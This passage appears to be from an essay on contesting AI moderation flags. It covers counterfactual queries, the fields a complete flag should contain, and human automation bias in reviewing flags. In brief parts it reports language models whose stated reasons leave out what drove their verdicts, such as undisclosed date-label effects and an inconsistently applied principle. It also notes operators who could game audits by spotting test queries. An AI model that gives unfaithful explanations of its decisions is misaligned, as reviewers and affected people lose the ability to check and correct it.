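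Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" reveals the pattern, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it doesn't apply to him. For mistakes in the record, such as the outdated debt figure in Aisha's mortgage application, a counterfactual helps only if it happens to mention the incorrect item.

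Court cases offer some support for putting evidence before explanation. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had been resolved. People with at least some access to evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109 cases, and those with none won one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. As Stewart acknowledges, this doesn't show that access caused the wins, because people with stronger cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win. Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure partly reflects how strong their case already was.

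### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the subject. Under Stewart's more specific proposal, people could ask for access within 30 days and run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

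The user whose post quoted a slur could test whether naming the politician changes the verdict. If it doesn't, the AI reviewer's verdict may not depend on who said the words. The user could also replace the slur with one aimed at a different group. If that version passes, the reviewer is inconsistent, but perhaps it should have flagged both. A query the user chooses is a counterfactual, so it usually justifies a review rather than a reversal. It can justify a reversal when the altered input is the true one, as with Lena's corrected log, or when the reviewer is forbidden to rely on the altered feature, as may be the case with age in hiring.

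One objection is that people will use the queries to evade the rules. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a model's boundaries, and that investigators have tested landlords for discrimination in a similar way since 1968. This is less reassuring for platforms, where a spammer with 100 accounts would have 5,000 chances to find wording that passes. For content moderation, Stewart recommends only limited access, or access through a representative. Operators could also cheat by detecting test queries and answering them differently, so Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unfamiliar queries. Huang and Grote add that queries could leak private information or help someone copy the model, and that privileged people are best placed to exploit what they learn.

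The computing cost looks manageable. On the earlier example platform, with 14,450 flags per million posts, if 1% of flagged people used all 50 queries, the AI reviewer would make about 7,200 extra checks, an increase of less than 1%. Case workers would cost far more. Freiesleben and colleagues respond to complaints about cost by questioning whether an organisation that can't support contestation should automate the decision at all. Their argument is persuasive for accusations of cheating but less so for spam filters. It makes sense to start with cheaper measures, such as showing people the input and letting them add context, and to reserve test queries for serious consequences like the loss of an account.

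| Kind of error | Evidence that defeats it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The input the AI reviewer received, the correct version, and a new verdict on it | The operator has the input and can rerun the check; the flagged person is likeliest to spot the mistake |
| Missing context | Relevant facts the AI reviewer never considered, such as earlier drafts or the source of a quotation | Usually the flagged person, the programmer or the agent's user |
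| Arbitrary verdict | Conflicting verdicts from equally good models, prompts or batches, which usually justify only a review | The operator |
| Misapplied rule | The full rule with its exceptions, the item's purpose, and decisions on similar items | The operator has the rules and past decisions; the flagged person can explain the purpose |
| Unclear rule | Disagreement among informed readers, or inconsistent past decisions | The operator or independent readers |
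| Mistaken rule | Nothing that overturns the flag under the current rule; only arguments for changing the rule | Anyone can make the argument, but only the rule's authors can act on it |

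## What a flag should contain

The operator often holds the evidence that would show a flag is wrong, but the person judging the flag sees only what the operator passes on. The contents of the flag therefore limit which mistakes that person can catch.

### A bare label and a complete flag

Suppose a nurse posts a photo with the caption: "I've got naloxone kits again, two doses in each. Pick one up at the Mill Street clinic on Thursday, or message me and I'll drop one off." Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the photo shows a health service poster with "FREE" across the top. The platform's AI reviewer processes the caption but not the photo, and removes the post. The nurse and the moderator who handles the appeal receive the same label: "Removed: drug sales."

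The nurse can do little except reply that nobody was selling drugs. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) call an unsupported claim like this label a *supposition argument*, which the other side can dispute just by supposing the opposite. The moderator then has two unsupported claims and a caption that has already misled the AI reviewer.

The nurse is invented, but platforms do make this kind of mistake. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* warns that they may misread advice on reducing the harm of drugs as promotion of drug use and sales. According to AIVL's *Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok*, the New Zealand group KnowYourStuffNZ was banned after warning that people were selling a dangerous stimulant as MDMA, and all its appeals failed or went unanswered. Meta's *Our Approach to Illicit Drugs and Supporting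 Communities* says that people may discuss recovery to raise awareness, educate others and direct them to help. But Pinsof and York (2026), in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, report that simply talking about prescription medication can trigger a removal. Advocacy groups collect the worst cases, so their accounts don't show how common these mistakes are.

A complete flag on the nurse's post might look like this:

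| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Rule 7.2, version of 3 March 2026: "Do not offer to sell or trade drugs, including medicines. Telling people how to get a medicine legally is allowed." |
| Place | Caption, first and second sentences |
| Evidence | "I've got naloxone kits again"; "message me and I'll drop one off" |
| Reasoning | Naloxone is a medicine. Arranging delivery by private message is an offer to sell it. |
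| Not seen | The attached photo, the comments and the user's profile |
| Strongest reason the flag may be wrong | The caption mentions no price, and clinics often give naloxone away. |
| Action | Post removed on 12 October 2026. The platform can restore it in full. No penalty on the account. |
| How to contest | Select "Request review" by 12 April 2027. You can add text and images. |
| Record identifier | F-20418 |

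A moderator can find the error by reading the reasoning field. Rule 7.2 covers only offers to sell or trade, and "message me and I'll drop one off" mentions no payment. The moderator can spot this gap without knowing about naloxone or the model. The nurse might still have planned to ask for money in private, so the gap alone may justify only a closer look. The moderator can see from the "not seen" field that the photo needs checking, and the poster in it is good grounds for restoring the post.

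### The mistakes each field can reveal

Quoting the exact *rule*, including its exceptions, helps people notice when the rule doesn't cover the item. Thomas (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes how Instagram removed about ten posts by the M+A Hotline, which explains how people can legally obtain abortion pills. Meta's rules treat such guidance differently from an offer to sell medicines, so quoting the relevant rule would have made the mistake much easier to see. Quoting the rule also saves moderators from searching a long policy, which *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) lists as a benefit of AI systems that highlight the relevant clause. Including the rule's *version* lets people catch a flag that relies on an outdated rule, or on one that the platform introduced after the user posted.

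The *place* and the *evidence* show when the AI has misread an item, misquoted it or confused it with another. In *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth* (Elvin, 2026), Instagram's AI help tool told Elvin that a Story from 30 July had "promoted drug use". Elvin could find only pictures from the set of a show among that day's Stories, and the tool could not display the removed one until Elvin filed an appeal. Anyone in that position has to contest the flag before finding out what it is about. For code, the best evidence is an input that makes the program fail, and for an agent it is the exact command. Ordinary software should copy quotations from the item, because a language model may alter them.

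The *reasoning* should connect each condition in the rule to a piece of evidence, so that a person can dispute one connection without rebutting everything. A connection may be faulty because it misclassifies something. Dignum and colleagues give the example of counting someone's adult children as dependants, and the nurse's flag similarly counts a gift as a sale.

The *not seen* field helps people find missing context. The operator's software can fill in this field accurately because it has a record of what it sent to the model. A complete list would be endless, so the field should cover only closely related material, such as attached images, the rest of the conversation, or other code that calls the changed function. The *strongest reason the flag may be wrong* field gives an innocent reading that a hurried moderator might not think of.

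Stating the *action* lets people notice a penalty that is too harsh or that continues after a successful appeal. Elvin found out about a restriction on the account only after asking why Stories that used to get at least 10,000 views were getting around 800. Stating the action also helps human reviewers identify which flags are urgent because they involve consequences the reviewers cannot undo later.

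The *instructions for contesting* help people act on the mistakes they find in a flag, but don't reveal those mistakes. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita et al., 2025) cites a study in which explanations made people feel more fairly informed but did not by themselves prompt them to question the decision process. The *record identifier* links the flag to the stored input and the model version, so someone can rerun the check or discover that an appeal dealt with the wrong post. A confidence score is a possible tenth field if the operator has calibrated it.

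### When explanations help

Earlier experiments give little reason to think that replacing most of these fields with a longer explanation would help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They scored 88% when the display also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI.

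Explanations brought no significant overall gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, though, the highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already recognise the mistakes.

Explanations worked better when they made an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting didn't change how often people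 accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlighting. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but were tedious to follow, and they did no better than the suggestion alone.

In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. An AI reviewer usually can't mark its own mistakes so clearly, but ordinary software can catch a few of them, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the post.

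*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier research. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but there the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves to explain results that were already known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

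The unsuccessful cases include one close to content moderation, in which highlighted words did not help people detect toxic comments. People can't verify that a comment is toxic the way they can trace a path through a maze, but they can check some of the facts behind the judgement, such as whether the nurse asked for money. A false quotation undermines the argument for a flag, but the post may still break the rule, just as a maze's exit may be correct even if the path drawn to it crosses a wall.

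### Experiments with language models

More recent experiments have tested explanations written by language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. The AI was right half the time in both experiments.

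| Experiment | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
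| | The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the first experiment, links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it visibly contradicted itself. In one contradictory explanation, more than two-thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

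Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures suggest that the reasoning trace helped about as much. Treating each rejected answer as an overturned flag gives a d′ of about 0.54 for the two-sided arguments and 0.57 for the trace, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. People who saw the two-sided arguments rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones. There were also only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. This is modest evidence for including the strongest reason a flag may be wrong, but doing so adds only a sentence or two.

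Sometimes an explanation alone is very useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by ChatGPT-5 on LSAT questions, with 20 people in each condition. The explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right answer rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. People with explanations scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Expert-written explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues helped less.

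Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one study, people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, which made them more confident but not more accurate. The difference may arise because readers can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage itself, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

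### Reasons that didn't cause the flag

A language model may give a fluent reason for a flag that it raised because of something else. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what influenced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by inserting something into the input and checking whether the decision changes. The explanation should mention the insertion if and only if the decision changes. Conversely, an operator could delete "Mill Street" from the nurse's post. If the flag disappears, the street name influenced the verdict, perhaps because drug dealers often mention it, and the reasoning in the table is incomplete.

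In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

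Explanations from newer models contain information about their decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked other models to predict how each one would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. The explanations closed 11–37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer. This is a reason to have the AI reviewer explain its own flags instead of having a second model explain them.

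But 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation may influence its decision process. An operator that adds a reasoning field should measure precision and recall again, because the AI reviewer may now flag different posts.

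Evidence that people can check independently is useful whether or not the stated reason is faithful. The poster in the nurse's photo supports restoring the post even if the street name triggered the flag. If the caption had listed prices, the post would have broken the rule whatever triggered the flag. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions made with AI advice. That is reasonable for a single flag, but the operator still needs to know if the street name was the trigger, or the AI reviewer will keep removing the clinic's posts.

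A flag can quote a post accurately and still mislead by leaving out context, as it would if the nurse had written "it's free" in the sentence after the one the AI reviewer quoted. Moderators should therefore see the whole post with the quoted words marked.

### A short first layer

The complete flag on the nurse's post runs to more than 100 words, and a flag on a large code change could be far longer. A moderator with hundreds of cases won't read all of that. A longer explanation can also be more persuasive without being more accurate. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, 2026) studied 124 people who judged the political leaning of news articles with help from GPT-4. Their odds of switching decisions were about three times higher with detailed explanations than with brief ones. Detailed explanations could also increase agreement with the AI even when the AI contradicted the publisher's label.

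A flag can have a short first layer with the complete record behind it, but it is risky to put the decisive evidence behind a link because people may never open it. In the experiment with links to sources, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. The sources may not explain the whole difference, since more careful people may have been more likely to click.

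For the nurse's post, the first layer could be:

> **Removed under rule 7.2: offering to sell or trade drugs**
> Drug or medicine: "naloxone kits"
> Offer to sell or trade: "message me and I'll drop one off"
> Not checked: attached photo
> Possible mistake: no price mentioned; clinics often give naloxone away
> Request a review by 12 April 2027 | Full record F-20418

This keeps the match between each condition and its evidence, which is the useful part of the reasoning, and leaves out the persuasive prose. The moderator's screen should also show the original post and its photo beside these lines, so that the moderator can check the poster without clicking. The full wording of the rule, the list of unseen material, and the technical details can stay in the record for difficult cases.

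## Why human reviewers accept wrong flags

A moderator who has the whole post, the exact rule and the quoted evidence on one screen may still confirm a wrong flag because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated judgement and discount evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. Confirming a wrong flag is a *commission error*, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt. Overlooking a threat that the AI reviewer failed to flag is an *omission error*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

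*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, that produced both errors. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

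The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. An AI reviewer can likewise improve moderators' work overall while making them worse at the cases it gets wrong.

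### Effort, attention, trust and responsibility

The simplest proposed cause is that accepting a machine's answer takes less effort than checking it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures stand than the others did, but also rejected fewer right ones. The extra work made them demand more evidence before rejecting a figure, but barely changed their accuracy or their ability to recognise errors. A screen that requires a written reason for overturning a flag, but not for confirming one, also makes rejecting more work than accepting.

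Another cause is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that people with several tasks shift their attention away from the task the machine is handling. They may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to point out a cancer, radiologists looked at the cancer less, and the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%.

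People may also believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.59). But overrating the aid can't be the whole explanation, because students on average underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its recommendations were right, when 94% were, yet they still followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

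Reviewers may also defer to wrong advice from people. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that gave clinicians the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy regardless of the label. A moderator might therefore defer just as readily to a colleague's flag.

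In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong recommendations. This correlation (0.66) was the strongest in the experiment, but the students were asked about responsibility afterwards, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. In a follow-up experiment, adding a second person to share the monitoring did not reduce either kind of error. Responsibility for a flag is also easy to pass on. The AI reviewer's designers may accept more wrong flags because moderators will check them, while the moderators may assume that anyone whose case they get wrong will appeal.

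Most of this theory predates modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence of automation bias has since accumulated for tasks involving generative AI. It describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias, and says the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

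Reviewers who seem to defer to the AI sometimes lack the knowledge to check it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that terms such as "over-reliance" can misrepresent the causes of errors and lead to ineffective remedies. Results from Beck and colleagues support this. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Most of the others rejected the figure, so they weren't deferring to the AI, and telling them to be more suspicious would have made this mistake more common.

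### Reviewing ads with flags shown and hidden

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the experiments that most closely resemble ordinary flag review. It took place at Anoki, a company that generates 15-second video ads from product listings. Several AI reviewers check each ad and flag faults such as scenes where the product looks wrong, words the narrator mispronounces and claims the listing doesn't support. Human reviewers then accept or reject every flag and add any problems the AI reviewers missed.

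Five employees reviewed 120 ads, containing 562 scenes, with the flags on screen. Most ads had three reviewers and a third had only one, so the study used the majority view for each ad. By that measure, the product was wrong in 60% of scenes.

Two people then reviewed 60 of these ads with the flags hidden. On average, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, compared with 58% for the same ads when the flags were visible. One of the two had taken part in the first round two weeks earlier and had marked 57% of the scenes with the flags visible, but marked 19% without them. Any memory of the flags would probably have made this gap smaller.

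The flags may have helped people find real defects, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, or they may have led people to mark good scenes as defective. The returning reviewer's attention seems to have faded without flags. The reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the rate had stayed between 50% and 61%. (Anthropic's testers also became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as approval prompts accumulated.) But the other reviewer's rate held fairly steady without flags, and haste doesn't explain the whole gap. In reviews without flags that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with flags, people still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority on the same ads.

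The acceptance rate may not be evidence of over-trust either. Human reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags, while the AI reviewer's precision was only 0.46 (26 of 56 flags were right) on a separate set of 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing any flags. However, the AI reviewer flagged 70% of the scenes in the main round and only 47% of the separate set, so the main round probably contained more defects, which would have raised the AI reviewer's precision there.

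On the separate set, recall was 26/29 and the false positive rate was 30/91. If these rates also held in the main round, about 65% of its scenes were defective and about 84% of its product flags were correct, so reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags were slightly too sceptical. If the two people who worked without flags were right, only about three in ten flags were correct, and most of the accepted ones were wrong.

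Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance is due to over-trust, because everyone who labelled scenes in the main round saw the flags. Two people later reviewed some of the scenes without flags, but their labels are a poor standard for comparison because they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.17). Reviewers who saw the flags agreed much more (a kappa of 0.61), but this may be because they were all following the same flags.

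The same employees rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation flags, perhaps because these were easier to check. A reviewer can play one line and listen for one word, but judging a product means comparing a moving image with several photos. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught more mistakes when checking was easier.

But most of the pronunciation flags were probably wrong. Precision was 0.31 on lines that listeners had labelled without seeing the flags, and 0.21 on a fresh sample. If 79% of the flags in the main round were wrong, a perfect reviewer would have rejected 79%, close to the 82% that the employees rejected. Their high rejection rate may therefore just reflect a bad AI reviewer, and it doesn't show whether they rejected the right flags.

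Reviewers should decide more accurately when a flag is easy to check, which may mean they accept more flags. Garbled text on a product is easy to see, and reviewers accepted 90% of the flags for it, compared with 61% of those about a product's shape, colour, logo or markings. To test whether ease of checking matters, researchers would need independent labels for each kind of flag, so they could compare how often reviewers rightly and wrongly overturn them.

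The study also has evidence on omission errors. In scenes that several people reviewed, they marked 29 product problems that the AI reviewer had not flagged. Of these, 26 were marked by only one person, so the others either missed the problem or disagreed that it was one. Reviewers were better at finding unflagged problems in scripts, perhaps partly because the screen asked about the script every time. In 60 of the 88 reviews that reported a script problem, the AI reviewer had raised none.

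### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In radiology, researchers can compare a doctor's decision with an established diagnosis. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

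| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the wrong suggestions made a scan look more suspicious than it was, much as a wrong flag would. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow these suggestions than either of the other groups.

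The drops in the table don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, and some of the 12 scans may have been difficult to read anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the first ten suggestions served to establish its credibility. A real system might also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

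The aneurysm study is more informative here, because its readers also examined the scans without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false marks from the AI cut the share of readings rated unremarkable by 40 percentage points among inexperienced readers and by 13 points among moderately experienced ones. The share didn't change among very experienced readers, so they would probably have been just as suspicious of these scans without the AI.

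But skill doesn't always protect people. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older computer aid for detecting disease. The aid raised the detection rate of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points. An average over all readers would have hidden this drop among the best ones.

### When people resist the machine

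People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Beck and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and others showing that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. When the advice contradicted their first answer, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But the participants had already committed to an answer, whereas a moderator usually sees the flag before forming a view of the post.

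Aversion to AI doesn't necessarily make someone a better reviewer of flags, because a moderator who distrusts the AI reviewer will overturn more right flags as well as more wrong ones. Beck and colleagues found that people with negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate, but four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, which favoured suspicion. Suspicion might also help moderators when only 31% of flags are right, but it would do more harm than good if nearly all of them were. The experiment offers little support for the idea that early mistakes make people distrust AI, since three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the later ones.

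The best evidence that people can selectively reject wrong advice comes from a child-welfare hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

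The workers had good grounds for disagreeing with the score, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. They were more like the programmer who knows what a function is for than the moderator who sees only the sentence the AI reviewer saw. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes another encouraging result from the study, that a larger share of the families selected for investigation received services after the tool was introduced. But the study was observational and covered only one office, so it can't show how much of the resistance came from the workers' training, their information or their freedom to override the score.

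Familiarity with the task may help more generally. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the others used paid online participants, who had no stake in the outcome and a reason to hurry. But the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues were also experts, so expertise and a realistic task are not enough to prevent large errors.

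### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, and the combination did relatively better when people were creating something, such as text.

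When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The lie detector experiment by Loconte and colleagues fits the second pattern. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

This is a reason to choose carefully which flags people review, but it doesn't show that human review is generally useless. A shortfall could come from rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice, so the correct-overturn rate can't be inferred from the average. Experiments that give the person and the AI the same material also can't capture the main advantage of many human reviewers, which is knowing something the AI doesn't. For example, a moderator who can see the nurse's poster may improve on an AI reviewer that is better at reading captions.

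Comparison with the better of the two, the AI reviewer or the moderators, is also the wrong test for some purposes. If the AI reviewer is more accurate overall, a platform might get fewer errors by removing the moderators, but then nobody would correct the remaining errors or hear evidence from the people they affected.

### Can human review legitimise a bad system?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes reliably, which the evidence suggests people generally can't do. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They let agencies adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and they shift the blame for mistakes from the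 agency and the software's supplier to frontline staff.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

Green's proposal allows for one possible objection, that people sometimes do catch errors, as the hotline study shows. An agency could use evidence like that to support its plan, but without it could not assume that its staff would do as well.

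Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Others include treating the people affected with dignity and making sure that someone is accountable. The nurse might reasonably value a conversation with a moderator even if it didn't make the outcome more accurate. These reasons support involving a person, but they don't justify telling the public that the person will catch the mistakes.

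Another reply is that even poor review can help many people. In the earlier example of a platform with 9,950 wrong flags, moderators who overturned only 23% of them would still restore about 2,300 posts. If the platform abolished review because it misses most mistakes, those posts would stay down too.

But that benefit could disappear if the platform lowers its flagging threshold because it expects moderators to correct most of the mistakes. Green's criticism applies most strongly to platforms that do this without measuring how many wrong flags their reviewers overturn.

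## Review procedures that make disagreement easier

A review procedure is worth using only if it helps moderators tell the AI reviewer's wrong flags from its right ones, or helps the platform find out whether they can. Making moderators more suspicious of the AI reviewer isn't enough.

### Deciding before seeing the flag

The simplest procedure is to have moderators judge the post before they see the flag. The screen shows the nurse's caption, the photo and the rules on medicines, and the moderator records a provisional decision. The screen then reveals the flag, and the moderator keeps or changes the decision.

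Trials with language models give modest support at best for having people decide before they see the AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered alone first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds compared with 688). The AI alone scored close to 90%, so deferring to it was usually sensible. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how deciding first would work when many flags are wrong.

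People who already have the right answer may still accept a wrong flag if it looks well supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when the advice had no supporting citation, and only 35% of the time when it had one. The questions with citations may also have differed in other ways.

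Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of radiologists who judged scans before seeing an AI's advice and then relied on it less, even though the AI was more accurate.

Hiding the flag is difficult when moderators receive only flagged posts, because they know that the AI reviewer objected to every one. The platform can mix in unflagged posts, which also reveals violations that the AI reviewer missed. But if one post in four is unflagged, moderators have a third more posts to review. Moderators who must decide before seeing the flag also have to watch all of an hour-long video.

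### Delays and forced questions

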